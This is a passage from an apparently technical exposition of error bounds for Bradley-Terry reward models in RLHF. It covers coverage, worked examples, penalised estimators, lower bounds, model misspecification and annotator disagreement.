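Write c(z) for the norm of a pair's feature difference under the inverse of Σ + λI. This is the measure of coverage, and a large c(z) means poor coverage. A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz gives |Δ̂ − Δ*| ≤ c(z)·‖e‖_{Σ+λI}. Since the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots,

|Δ̂ − Δ*| ≤ C·c(z)·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)) + C·c(z)·√λ·B.

The first term is the confidence width and the second is the regularisation residual. The pessimistic estimates mentioned earlier subtract a bound of this kind from the scores.

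Coverage explains the failure in the earlier three-option example, which had 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 and one comparison of options 1 and 3. At λ = 0, c(z)² is 1.001 for the common pair and 1,001 for the rare one. For options 2 and 3, which nobody compared directly, it is 1,002. The width depends on c(z)²/n, which is about 0.001 for the common pair and 1 for the rare pair. Adding comparisons of options 1 and 2 raises c(z)² for the rare pair in proportion to n, so the rare pair's width doesn't shrink.

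The choice of pairs can matter as much as the number of comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) analyses d items that each have a free score and share no features. The table applies the coverage formula to some of the paper's designs, for 100 items and 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the chosen pairs. The standard errors assume that people split almost evenly on every compared pair.

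| Pairs that people compare | c(z) for the hardest pair | Standard error of Δ̂ for that pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible pair | 10 | 0.20 |
| One item against each of the others | 14 | 0.28 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, plus one pair across | 51 | 1.03 |
| Only neighbours along a line | 99 | 1.98 |

In the two-group design, about four of the 10,000 comparisons are made across the single link between the groups, and every estimate across groups depends on that link. Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error of the scores is of order d²/n under the first two designs and at least of order d³/n under the other two. The designs rank the same way in their simulations.

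Preference data for language models usually contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts, but shared features can make up for this. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives a small example with four options whose features are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). People compare the first option with the second and the third with the fourth, but make no comparisons between the two pairs. The feature differences, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), still determine both weights. If both pairs are equally common, c(z)² is 2 for each pair and only 1 for the first option against the fourth, so the estimate is more precise for a pair nobody compared than for the pairs in the data.

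### A worked example

Let d = 100, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and B = L = 1. Suppose every z has length 1 and the directions are evenly spread, so that Σ = I/100. At λ = 0, every pair of unit length then has c(z) = 10. With γ = 0.197 and C set to 1, the lemma gives

‖e‖_Σ ≤ √(103/(0.0387 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.52,

and the bound for one pair is ten times larger, about 5.2. But the norm limit already keeps both Δ̂ and Δ* between −1 and 1, so the error can't exceed 2. The bound tells us nothing here that we didn't know before anyone labelled a comparison.

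By comparison, the usual standard error from logistic regression uses the actual slopes of σ at the true differences. When directions are spread evenly in 100 dimensions, most true differences are close to zero, where the slope is about 0.25, so the standard error of Δ̂ is c(z)/√(0.25n) = 0.20 for every pair of unit length.

| Error in Δ | Bound from the lemma (λ = 0, C = 1) | Typical size without the norm limit |
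|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square over the compared pairs | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| One pair, chosen before seeing the labels | 5.2 | 0.20 |
| The worst of all pairs of unit length | 5.2 | 2.0 |

The bound for one pair is about 26 times the standard error. A factor of 10 comes from √(d + log(1/δ)), which is needed to cover all directions at once. The Cauchy-Schwarz step allows for the worst case, in which z points exactly along the error in the weights. For a pair in that direction the error is about 2.0, because the errors in all 100 directions add up, but a pair chosen in advance almost never points that way.

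An error bound can be tighter if it only has to cover a fixed list of pairs instead of every possible pair. For 10,000 pairs chosen before the labels are collected, a normal approximation puts the largest error below about 0.9 in 95% of datasets. The wider bound over all directions is worth using when optimising a language model, because optimisation searches for responses with high estimated reward and can therefore find the directions where the error is largest.

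The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from γ. In a standard error, label noise and curvature partly cancel, leaving a factor of 1/√0.25 = 2. The lemma instead bounds each by its worst case, which gives 1/γ = 5.1.

We guessed C = 1, which isn't far off in this example. Tracking the constants in the derivation above, with an explicit form of the concentration inequality, gives a bound of 3.0 for one pair at λ = 0, which is still above 2. With C = 1, the bound falls below 2 only at about 67,000 comparisons.

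Even a standard error of 0.20 is twice the root-mean-square size of the true differences, which is only 0.1 because a weight vector of length 1 is spread over 100 dimensions. Without the norm limit, the estimated weight vector would have a length of about 2.2. The limit reduces this to 1, which lowers the typical error to roughly 0.1, about the same as predicting a difference of zero for every pair. So 10,000 comparisons are too few to estimate reward differences precisely in this example, whichever formula one uses.

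### How the bound grows with the number of features

For evenly spread pairs of unit length, c(z) = √d and the bound for one pair is proportional to d/√n, so keeping the same bound with twice as many features takes about four times as many comparisons. The standard error is proportional to √(d/n), so keeping it the same takes only twice as many.

The difference is large at the scale of real models. With the 8,192 features and 140,000 comparisons of the earlier LLaMA 70B example, and otherwise the same assumptions, the standard error is 0.48 and the bound is 111. Bringing the bound below 2 would take more than 400 million comparisons. Real features are far from evenly spread, and Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to lie near a surface of much lower dimension. On such data, the nominal dimension d overstates the difficulty for familiar kinds of response,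 but c(z) can be far above √d for unfamiliar ones.

### What γ costs

Allowing larger reward differences makes the bound worse very quickly, because γ, the smallest slope, shrinks almost like exp(−LB). The bound applies γ to every pair in the dataset, even if hardly any have reward differences near the limit.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, soften this dependence. Their Lemma A.1 concerns the same norm-constrained estimator. In the notation used here, with the average covariance Σ and λ = 0, it reads

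‖e‖²_Σ ≤ (1/(γn))·[log(1/δ) + d·log(2e₀BLn/d)],

where e₀ ≈ 2.718 and the second logarithm is never less than 1. The bound on the error now grows as 1/√γ instead of 1/γ. The proof compares the total loss at θ* and at θ̂ directly, so it doesn't need a separate worst-case bound on the gradient. In exchange, d picks up a logarithmic factor. The published proof also drops a factor of 2 in a Taylor expansion, and restoring it doubles the right side.

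The next table uses the same d, n, δ and L as the worked example but increases B. Its values include the factor of 2 missing from the bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues.

| Largest allowed difference | γ | Zhu and colleagues (C = 1) | Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Largest possible error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 22 | 18 | 6 | 0.20 |
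| 5 | 0.0066 | 153 | 49 | 10 | 0.21 |

Both bounds exceed the largest possible error in every row, while the standard error barely changes because most true differences remain small even when the limit allows large ones. In a dataset where people nearly always agreed, the standard error would rise too. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) restates the same lemma and describes 1/γ as the difficulty of learning from nearly deterministic feedback. That description is accurate if large differences are common in the data, but 1/γ depends only on the differences the limit permits.

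Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that measuring the error with the curvature of the loss instead of Σ removes the factor from the confidence set itself, but the factor then reappears in the bounds on the resulting policies' performance. They keep Σ because it takes little computation to update after each new comparison. Their version also holds at every sample size simultaneously and allows the choice of the next pair to depend on earlier labels, neither of which Lemma 3.1 covers.

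### λ in the lemma is part of the measurement

The estimator θ̂ in Lemma 3.1 has a norm limit and no penalty. The parameter λ appears only in the norm that measures the estimator's error, so changing λ does not change θ̂. The term √λ·B is therefore not bias caused by a penalty.

The term is there because the data may leave some directions undetermined. Suppose a pair differs only along a direction in which no compared pair differs. Then c(z) = ‖z‖/√λ, and with the constants from the derivation the residual is

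(‖z‖/√λ) · 2√λ·B = 2B‖z‖.

λ has dropped out. What remains is the largest error that the norm limit permits, so for this pair the bound contains no information from the labels. For a pair along a direction with eigenvalue s, the residual is 2B‖z‖·√(λ/(s + λ)), which is small when λ is much smaller than s.

If Σ is invertible, one can set λ = 0 and the residual disappears. This also works when the undetermined directions are ones that the weights cannot use, such as a common shift of all scores in a model with one free score per option. For other cases Zhu and colleagues suggest

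λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n).

This choice makes λB² equal to the other term under the root, so the bound on ‖e‖_{Σ+λI} is only √2 times the part due to label noise and shrinks as 1/√n. The residual also shrinks for a pair that the data cover, but not for a pair along an undetermined direction, because there c(z) grows as λ falls.

In the worked example, the formula gives λ = 0.27, while the eigenvalues of Σ are only 0.01. With the constants tracked, the bound for one pair is 2.5, compared with 3.0 at λ = 0. As λ grows, the bound approaches 2, the limit we started with, but never goes below it. The example also shows that C = 1 can be safe only at λ = 0. For very large λ, C = 1 would imply an error below 1, but an estimate in an undetermined direction can be off by 2. The lemma can therefore hold for all λ only if C is at least 2.

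### The bias of an estimator with a penalty

Now suppose the developer does add a penalty and minimises

average loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

with the limit ‖θ‖ ≤ B still in place. The penalty adds λθ̂ to the gradient at the estimate. Repeating the curvature step with this extra term, and using θ̂ = θ* + e, gives

γ‖e‖²_Σ + λ‖e‖² ≤ −gᵀe − λθ*ᵀe.

The left side is the squared norm of e under the matrix γΣ + λI. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to both terms on the right and dividing by ‖e‖ leads to

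‖e‖_{γΣ+λI} ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γn)) + √λ·B.

The term √λ·B now comes from the penalty, whose gradient at the true weights is λθ* and pulls the estimate towards zero. In the norm defined by the inverse of γΣ + λI, this gradient has size at most λB/√λ = √λ·B. The pull remains even without label noise, so this is a true bias, and changing λ changes the estimate.

For a single pair with z = 1 and Δ* = 1, the estimate from the previous section with unlimited labels and λ = 0.1 is 0.68, so the bias is 0.32. The bound gives √0.1/√(0.197 + 0.1) = 0.58, which overstates the bias by a factor of 1.8. At λ = 0.01 the bias is 0.05 and the bound gives 0.22, so the bound becomes proportionally looser as the penalty weakens.

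If λ stays fixed while n grows, only the noise term shrinks. To balance the two terms, λ has to fall as

λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γn),

which is the formula of Zhu and colleagues multiplied by γ. A fixed penalty on the summed loss, whose bias fades as labels are added, follows this 1/n schedule automatically.

The formula balances two upper bounds, not the actual errors, so the penalty it gives may not be the one a developer should use. We can approximate the actual errors in the worked example by taking ‖θ*‖ = 1 and a slope of 0.25 for all pairs, and leaving out the norm limit. The table shows the typical error in Δ for a pair of unit length.

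| Penalty on the average loss | 10,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Fixed at λ = 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| λ = d/(B²n) | 0.089 | 0.020 |
| λ from the bound | 0.096 | 0.024 |
| So strong that every estimate is zero | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Under these assumptions, the best λ is d/(B²n). The λ from the bound is about five times larger, and at 10,000 comparisons it shrinks the average estimated difference to 5% of its true size. This does little harm because the labels are so noisy that strong shrinkage helps. With a million comparisons, this λ does worse than no penalty. The fixed penalty is as good as any at 10,000 comparisons, but its error is only a tenth lower at a million, because most of that error is bias.

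Li and Xu also warn that if the labels are separable, the size of the estimate along the direction in which it would otherwise go to infinity depends mainly on how strong the penalty or norm limit is.

### What no estimator can beat

Could a better method than maximum likelihood get a much smaller error from the same labels? Shah and colleagues answer this for d items with free scores and limited differences. They prove that for any estimator, once n exceeds a threshold that depends on coverage, some true scores within the limits make

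expected ‖e‖²_Σ ≥ constant · γ · d/n.

They prove a matching upper bound of constant · d/(γ²n) for maximum likelihood. Zhu and colleagues say that a similar argument shows Lemma 3.1 is optimal for general features.

Both results follow from the limited information in each label. If ‖θ − θ′‖²_Σ is small compared with 1/n, the weight vectors θ and θ′ produce almost the same distribution of labels, and no method can reliably tell them apart. This leaves an uncertainty of order 1/√n along each of the d directions, and the squares of these uncertainties sum to order d/n.

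The lower bound applies to the mean squared error over the compared pairs, for the least favourable true scores. It therefore supports the 0.52 in the worked example much better than the 5.2. It doesn't show that the error for any particular pair must be large, or that actual human preferences are as unfavourable as the ones in the proof.

Shah and colleagues describe their bounds as sharp up to constants, which is true when the limit on the differences is fixed. But the ratio of the upper bound to the lower one is proportional to 1/γ³, so it grows by a factor of about 26,000 when the largest allowed difference goes from 1 to 5. This gap is more than wide enough to allow the improvement in the dependence on γ that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found.

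For one pair, Li and Xu give the classical Cramér-Rao bound, under which an estimator that is unbiased near the true weights has an expected squared error of at least the squared standard error, 0.20² in the example. Penalised estimators are biased, so this bound does not apply to them, and some reach 0.089.

Li and Xu also prove a bound that allows for bias, on the largest error among the compared pairs. For any estimator there are true weights for which this error is at least

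max c(z)/√n

with probability 1/4 or more, provided that this number is below the largest allowed difference. In the worked example it equals 0.1. The proof needs only two weight vectors, whose predictions for the worst-covered pair differ by 2c(z)/√n. The resulting datasets are so similar that even the best test picks the wrong vector at least a quarter of the time.

This lower bound has no √d apart from the part inside c(z). Li and Xu show that the √d can also be removed from the upper bound for compared pairs. Once n exceeds a threshold that depends on coverage, maximum likelihood without any norm limit or penalty has a finite solution with high probability. With enough further data, its error comes within constant and logarithmic factors of the lower bounds. These factors grow with the largest true difference among the compared pairs, so the result is strongest when people disagree fairly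 often.

We have to assume some limit on the true differences, because without one the worst-case expected error is infinite for every estimator, as both Shah and colleagues and Li and Xu prove. If a hundred people compare two responses and all choose the same one, the true difference might be 10 or 20. The chance of a unanimous result is above 99% in both cases, so we can't tell from the labels which it is.

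## Residual terms that more comparisons do not remove

For a pair that the data cover well, the error bound of a linear reward model goes to zero as comparisons accumulate, as long as any penalty on the weights also shrinks. This assumes that the features stay fixed, that some setting of the weights gives the true rewards, and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If one of these assumptions fails, part of the error may remain however many comparisons people make.

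### The constant for non-linear rewards

When developers train the whole network, the reward is a non-linear function of the parameters θ. The gradient ∇Δ_θ of a pair's reward difference Δ_θ then replaces the feature difference z, which is the gradient when the reward is linear. Σ becomes the average of ∇Δ_θ(∇Δ_θ)ᵀ at the true parameters θ*.

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

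‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + b₂/γ + b₁b₂B)B²).

d is the total number of parameters, b₁ bounds the length of the gradient of a single score, and b₂ bounds the size of the score's matrix of second derivatives. If b₂ = 0, the reward is linear and the formula reduces to the one in Lemma 3.1. Otherwise, the two terms with b₂ do not depend on n.

These terms come from the curvature of the loss. Its matrix of second derivatives at θ is

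average of σ′(Δ_θ)∇Δ_θ∇Δ_θᵀ + average of (σ(Δ_θ) − y)∇²Δ_θ.

For a linear reward, the second average is zero and the first is at least γΣ. For a non-linear reward, the gradients at θ and θ* differ by an amount proportional to b₂ and to the distance between the two points. That distance is at most 2B, which gives the term b₁b₂B. The second average can also be negative and cancel some of the curvature. Since σ(Δ_θ) − y lies between −1 and 1, this average is at least −2b₂, and dividing by γ gives the term b₂/γ.

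The worst-case bound is very cautious because, at θ*, σ(Δ*) − y is label noise with mean zero, so the second average shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The constant therefore doesn't show that any error remains. Zhu and colleagues leave finding a bound that vanishes as an open problem.

The constant can easily dominate the rest of the bound. In the earlier worked example, with 100 parameters, B = 1, γ = 0.197, C = 1 and evenly spread gradients of length 1 (so b₁ = 0.5), the norm limit alone keeps ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ below 0.2. With b₂ = 0.1, the constant contributes 0.75. It falls below 0.2 only if b₂ is less than about 0.007, which means the reward is almost linear.

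### A bound that vanishes, and its conditions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a bound that does go to zero. They split the troublesome average into its value at θ*, which shrinks with n, and its change between θ* and θ, which is proportional to the distance between them. If E stands for ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI}, the result is

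a₁E − a₂E² ≤ a₀.

The noise term a₀ is of order √(d/n). At λ = 0, a₁ approaches γ as n grows, while a₂ measures how non-linear the reward is. The published proof leaves out a factor of ½ in a Taylor expansion, but the gradient argument from the previous section gives the same inequality without it.

The inequality holds when E is below the smaller root of a quadratic equation or above the larger one. For large n, the smaller root is roughly a₀/a₁, and it goes to zero as n grows. To bound E by the smaller root, Chen and colleagues need n to be large enough for the roots to exist and B to be small enough that no permitted estimate can lie beyond the larger root. They also need α, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, to be positive, because a₂ grows as α^(−3/2).

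To see how restrictive this is, suppose the scores in the 100-parameter example are quadratic in the parameters, with b₂ = 0.01 and no individual second derivative above 0.001. Even with γ at its maximum of 0.25, B must be below about 0.002. A reward difference can then vary by only about 0.004 across all permitted parameter settings. The theorem requires roughly 2.2 billion comparisons to apply, and about 20 billion before its bound improves on what the norm limit already guarantees.

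Evenly spread gradients are the best case, because α can't exceed 1/d when gradients have length 1. If the limit on individual second derivatives stays fixed, the permitted B falls at least as fast as d^(−5/2). The theorem shows that Zhu and colleagues' constant is avoidable in principle, but it assumes the search starts extremely close to the true parameters.

### When the smallest eigenvalue is zero

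Σ is an average of n matrices, each built from a single gradient and of rank at most 1, so its rank is at most n. When parameters outnumber comparisons, Σ therefore has at least d − n zero eigenvalues. *RewardBench 2*, for example, trained 8 billion parameters on about 270,000 comparisons. With α = 0, the theorem gives no bound.

In a Llama model, doubling the value weights of an attention layer and halving its output weights leaves every score unchanged. The gradient along this direction is therefore zero for every prompt and response, so α is zero however many comparisons are collected. Labels also can't distinguish θ* from other parameter settings that give the same rewards, although this doesn't worsen Δ.

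Chen and colleagues argue that any error bound becomes meaningless when α = 0. One of their examples suggests a milder conclusion. The reward is linear, and four responses have the features (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). People compare the first with the second and the second with the third, but never see the fourth. The labels contain no information about the third weight, so α = 0. Chen and colleagues show that the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues then never picks the fourth response, even when it is the best.

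But the comparisons still determine the reward differences among the first three responses well. Coverage, c(z), distinguishes these pairs from those that include the fourth response, whereas the smallest eigenvalue is a single value for the whole dataset. When a reward model has far more parameters than there are comparisons, a useful bound has to be specific to each pair.

### The objection to the linear bound

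Chen and colleagues also criticise the linear bound in Lemma 3.1 because its term λB² does not shrink as n grows. This is true only if λ stays fixed, and λ can be zero whenever Σ is invertible. Invertibility of Σ is the same condition as α > 0, which they need anyway.

At λ = 0 the linear version of the new bound is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (1/γ)√((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n).

The new bound depends on d, n and γ in the same way as the lemma, but has explicit constants instead of an unknown C. In the linear worked example it equals 0.61, compared with 0.52 for the lemma with C = 1. A fixed λ above zero multiplies the new bound by 1 + λ/α. With λ = 0.27 and α = 0.01, this raises the bound to about 17, so at 10,000 comparisons it is much weaker than the lemma it is meant to improve.

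A second theorem evaluates Σ at the fitted parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so developers can compute the bound. In the linear example, this raises the bound from 0.61 to about 21. For a network, developers would also need limits on the second and third derivatives of the scores, which are hard to obtain for a language model.

### Choosing comparisons in HalfCheetah

The theory is more useful as a guide to collecting data. Chen and colleagues propose choosing new comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, evaluated at the current estimate. They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a reward model of 84 parameters, which matches a network with 40 inputs and only two hidden units. They labelled the comparisons with the simulator's own reward.

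They trained one reward model on 100 comparisons, a second on those 100 plus 50 more chosen at random, and a third on the same 100 plus 50 chosen by their method. They evaluated all three on the same 10,000 comparisons.

| Training data | Accuracy | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 comparisons | 73.4% | 0.57 |
| 50 more, random | 77.4% | 0.68 |
| 50 more, chosen | **96.4%** | **0.99** |

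This is a large gain from 50 comparisons, but the table doesn't show the spread across repeated runs. The method also constrains the parameters during retraining, so the choice of comparisons may not explain the whole gain. Σ can have full rank with 84 parameters and 150 comparisons, but not for a language-model reward model trained on fewer comparisons than it has parameters.

### Counting reward functions instead of parameters

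Another approach ignores the parameters and bounds the error in Δ directly. Suppose the reward model comes from a list of M candidate functions, one of which is the true reward. For each candidate, consider the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true reward. If the candidate predicts probability q for a choice with true probability p, that comparison multiplies the expected square root of the ratio by

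√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)).

This factor is at most exp(−γ(Δ − Δ*)²/8), where Δ is the candidate's reward difference. A candidate with large errors on the compared pairs is therefore very unlikely to fit the labels as well as the true reward does. Adding up these small probabilities over all M candidates shows that the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ(Δ̂ − Δ*)² ≤ (8/γ) log(M/δ),

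where the sum on the left runs over the n comparisons.

The right side doesn't depend on n, so the average squared error falls as 1/n. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 comparisons, γ = 0.197 and δ = 5%, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.20. With a million candidates it is at most 0.26.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, use this approach to study language models that keep collecting comparisons during training. They assume a finite class that contains the true reward. To extend the bound to a new pair, they take any two functions in the class and divide their disagreement about the new pair by

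√(ξ + the sum of their squared disagreements on past comparisons),

where ξ is a small positive constant. The largest such ratio, U, is the uncertainty of the new pair. It follows directly that the error in Δ for this pair is at most U times √(ξ + (8/γ) log(M/δ)). For a linear reward, U reduces to a measure of coverage. For a network, finding U means searching over the whole class, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge can be computationally demanding.

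The approach does not depend on a smallest eigenvalue, but its error bound grows with the number of possible functions. A network with 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each is one of 2^(128 billion) possible networks. Even if rewards differ by at most 1, the bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.5 only after about 14 trillion comparisons. Many of these networks compute nearly the same rewards, so grouping them before counting would reduce the number of comparisons required.

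### When the class does not contain the true reward

A smaller class of reward functions has a tighter bound but may exclude the true reward. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to bounds based on class size, but it also applies to their own theorems, which assume that some permitted parameter setting gives the true reward.

Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the reward model is θ times length. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best θ is zero, and the model scores every answer the same. Its estimate of the reward difference is then off by 1 for both pairs that include the medium answer, and more labels do not reduce this error.

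The error also depends on which pairs people compare. If 80% of comparisons are between the short and medium answers and the rest are between the medium and long answers, θ converges to 0.57. The model then scores the long answer 1.14 higher than the short one, although they are equally good. Adding length squared as a feature removes the error but requires estimating one more weight.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains a bound that separates the two sources of error. The paper's model gives each response an average reward and a standard deviation, which represents disagreement between people. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because multiplying all of them by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore adds anchor labels, which record whether a response exceeds each of two quality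 thresholds, one low and one high.

They approximate the average and the logarithm of the standard deviation with K basis functions each, such as pieces of a spline. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t), the combined error of the two estimated functions is at most

C[√(1 + 1/w)·K^(−m/d) + (1/w)√((K + t)/n_pref) + √((K + t)/n_anc)].

n_pref is the number of comparisons, n_anc is the number of anchor labels, w is the weight of the anchor labels in the loss, d is the number of features, and m measures how smooth the true functions are. The first term is the approximation error, which depends on K but not on the amount of data. The other two terms are sampling error and grow with K.

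The next table shows the bound for d = m = 2, w = C = 1 and 95% confidence, with equal numbers of comparisons and anchor labels.

| Basis functions | Approximation error | Total, 10,000 of each label | Total, 1,000,000 of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.215 | 0.149 |
| 30 | 0.047 | **0.163** | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.218 | **0.035** |

With 10 basis functions, a hundred times as much data reduces the bound by less than a third, so developers have to use more basis functions as the data grow. Adding only comparisons is also not enough. With 100 basis functions, a million comparisons and 10,000 anchor labels, the bound is still 0.126.

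If K grows at the best rate, the bound falls as n^(−m/(2m+d)), where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes. This is the classical rate for estimating a smooth function, and it is very slow when d is large. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the experiments has d = 3,072 features, so with m = 2, halving the bound would take 2^1538 times as many labels. Reward models can learn from realistic amounts of data only if the true reward has a much simpler structure than smoothness alone implies.

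### The constant in the AdvPO theorem

A residual term can also disappear between a theorem and the algorithm built on it. AdvPO is a method for training a language model cautiously against an uncertain reward. It comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They bound the error in a single score by

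|r*(x, a) − r̂(x, a)| ≤ b√(φᵀA⁻¹φ) + constant.

Here φ is the last-layer feature vector of the response, A is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over all responses in the preference data, and b depends on the data and the confidence level. The first term is a confidence width. The constant accounts for the part of the true reward that a linear function of the last-layer features cannot represent.

The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel is positive definite. This kernel is a matrix of inner products between the gradients for different training examples. In the infinitely wide limit it hardly changes during training, so the network behaves much like a linear model with fixed features. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing its success in other work on language models, but this is at best indirect evidence that it holds for a given reward model.

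They drop the constant because it is the same for every response and so doesn't affect their ranking by uncertainty. That is correct for ranking, but AdvPO also searches for the worst reward function within a region around the fitted output weights, and the size of this region reflects only the first term. If the constant isn't zero, the true reward may lie outside the region. The constant counts twice in a difference between two responses, so a value of 0.5 permits an extra error of 1 in Δ.

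The matrix A raises a separate problem because it sums over the features of single responses, while the labels depend only on differences between the features of paired responses. Suppose one feature marks whether a response contains code, and in every training pair either both responses contain code or neither does. The comparisons then carry no information about the weight of this feature. Yet many training responses contain code, so the uncertainty estimated from A still shrinks as data accumulate. If the language model later chooses between an answer with code and one without, the first term may greatly understate the error. Replacing φφᵀ with zzᵀ would avoid this.

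### One fitted difference for people who disagree

Even a perfectly flexible reward model leaves a residual if there is no single Δ* to estimate. Suppose response a is blunt and response b is polite. For 70% of people the reward difference between a and b is 1, and for the other 30% it is −4. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the dataset doesn't record who made which choice. The share of choices in favour of a is

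0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−4) = 0.517.

The fitted difference therefore converges to log(0.517/0.483) ≈ 0.07. The average reward difference is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the fitted model scores a above b although b has the higher average reward. About 3,300 people would have to label the pair to distinguish 0.07 from zero at the 95% confidence level. More labels would only increase the statistical confidence in ranking a above b.

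The strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the fitted difference. However strongly they disliked a, the fitted difference would not fall below 0.05, because a person can't choose b more than 100% of the time. The estimate is also wrong when everyone prefers the same response but by different amounts. If half of people have a difference of 1 and half have 5, the estimate converges to 1.83 rather than the average of 3.

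The right value for the blunt response depends on the goal. A majority prefers it, so developers who treat labels as votes may be content with 0.07. The average of −0.5 requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which the model infers from how consistently each person chooses. The model therefore cannot distinguish someone who cares little about politeness but always picks the polite answer from someone who cares a great deal.

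### Borda counts and the choice of alternatives

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term hidden context for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), they connect how preference learning handles hidden context to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives.

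The connection is easy to derive when each response has a free score and all pairs are equally common. With unlimited labels, setting the slope of the loss with respect to the score of a to zero gives

Σ σ(r̂_a − r̂_j) = Σ P(a beats j),

where both sums run over the other responses j. The right side is the Borda count of a. Adding ½ to both sides for a comparison of a with itself turns the left side into the same increasing function of the score for every response. The fitted scores must therefore have the same order as the Borda counts. IPO's target likewise follows this order.

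A Borda count depends on which alternatives are in the data. The example below adds a third response, c, which both groups dislike, though the minority dislikes a more. In the fitted scores below, b is set to zero.

| Response | Reward for the 70% | Reward for the 30% | Average reward | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −4 | −0.5 | 1.24 | −0.27 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
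| c | −3 | −2 | −2.7 | 0.35 | −1.71 |

With only a and b in the data, the fit put a ahead by 0.07. It now puts b ahead by 0.27, although nobody has changed their mind about either response. Here the fit moved towards the average reward, but other alternatives could move it away from that average.

The three pairs together also show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The log odds are 0.07 for a over b and 2.60 for b over c, so the model predicts 2.67 for a over c, but the actual value is 0.96. A single pair with one label per person can't show this, because some reward difference fits any choice probability exactly, but repeated labels from the same people can. If everyone judged a and b twice, independently, 37% would choose a both times, compared with 27% if everyone had the same reward difference of 0.07.

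### Modelling disagreement

Fang and colleagues divide approaches to this problem into methods that use information about annotators to learn personal or group rewards, and methods, including their own, that replace each score with a distribution. They found that Bradley-Terry models trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response had smaller reward differences than models trained on majority votes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by giving the two responses closer rewards.

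A standard deviation for each response doesn't by itself correct the sign in the two-group example. With normally distributed rewards, the probability of choosing a is

Φ((r_a − r_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the average and s the standard deviation. If this probability is 0.517, r_a must exceed r_b whatever the standard deviations are. Anchor labels can change the result because they contain information about each response separately.

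In the experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and about 20,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, the Bradley-Terry model scored 79.4% on RewardBench. The version with a standard deviation but no anchors scored 78.7%, and the three versions with anchors scored between 79.9% and 83.8%. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models used as judges, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned rather than from a better description of human disagreement.

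The standard deviation can still help in choosing between responses. In best-of-N sampling, Fang and colleagues chose responses by a low quantile of the reward distribution instead of its mean, which penalises responses that divide people. The chosen responses scored higher on average, but those scores came from another reward model, so it is unclear whether a dissatisfied minority would have preferred them.

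## What an error bound implies about preference accuracy

The bounds so far limit the error in Δ, which nobody can measure on human data. Developers usually report preference accuracy instead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an exact formula relates accuracy to this error. Accuracy is always close to its ceiling when the error is small, but the error can be large even when accuracy is high.

### The accuracy ceiling and the shortfall

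Take a pair with true difference Δ*. People choose the response with the higher true reward with probability σ(|Δ*|), so a reward model that gets the sign right predicts a new choice correctly with that probability. A reward model that gets the sign wrong is correct with probability 1 − σ(|Δ*|). No predictor can do better than always favouring the response with the higher true reward, so the accuracy ceiling is

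E[σ(|Δ*|)],

where E is the average over new comparisons. A wrong sign lowers the accuracy on a pair by

σ(|Δ*|) − (1 − σ(|Δ*|)) = tanh(|Δ*|/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 at zero towards 1. Averaging over all pairs gives

ceiling − accuracy = E[tanh(|Δ*|/2) · 1(wrong sign)],

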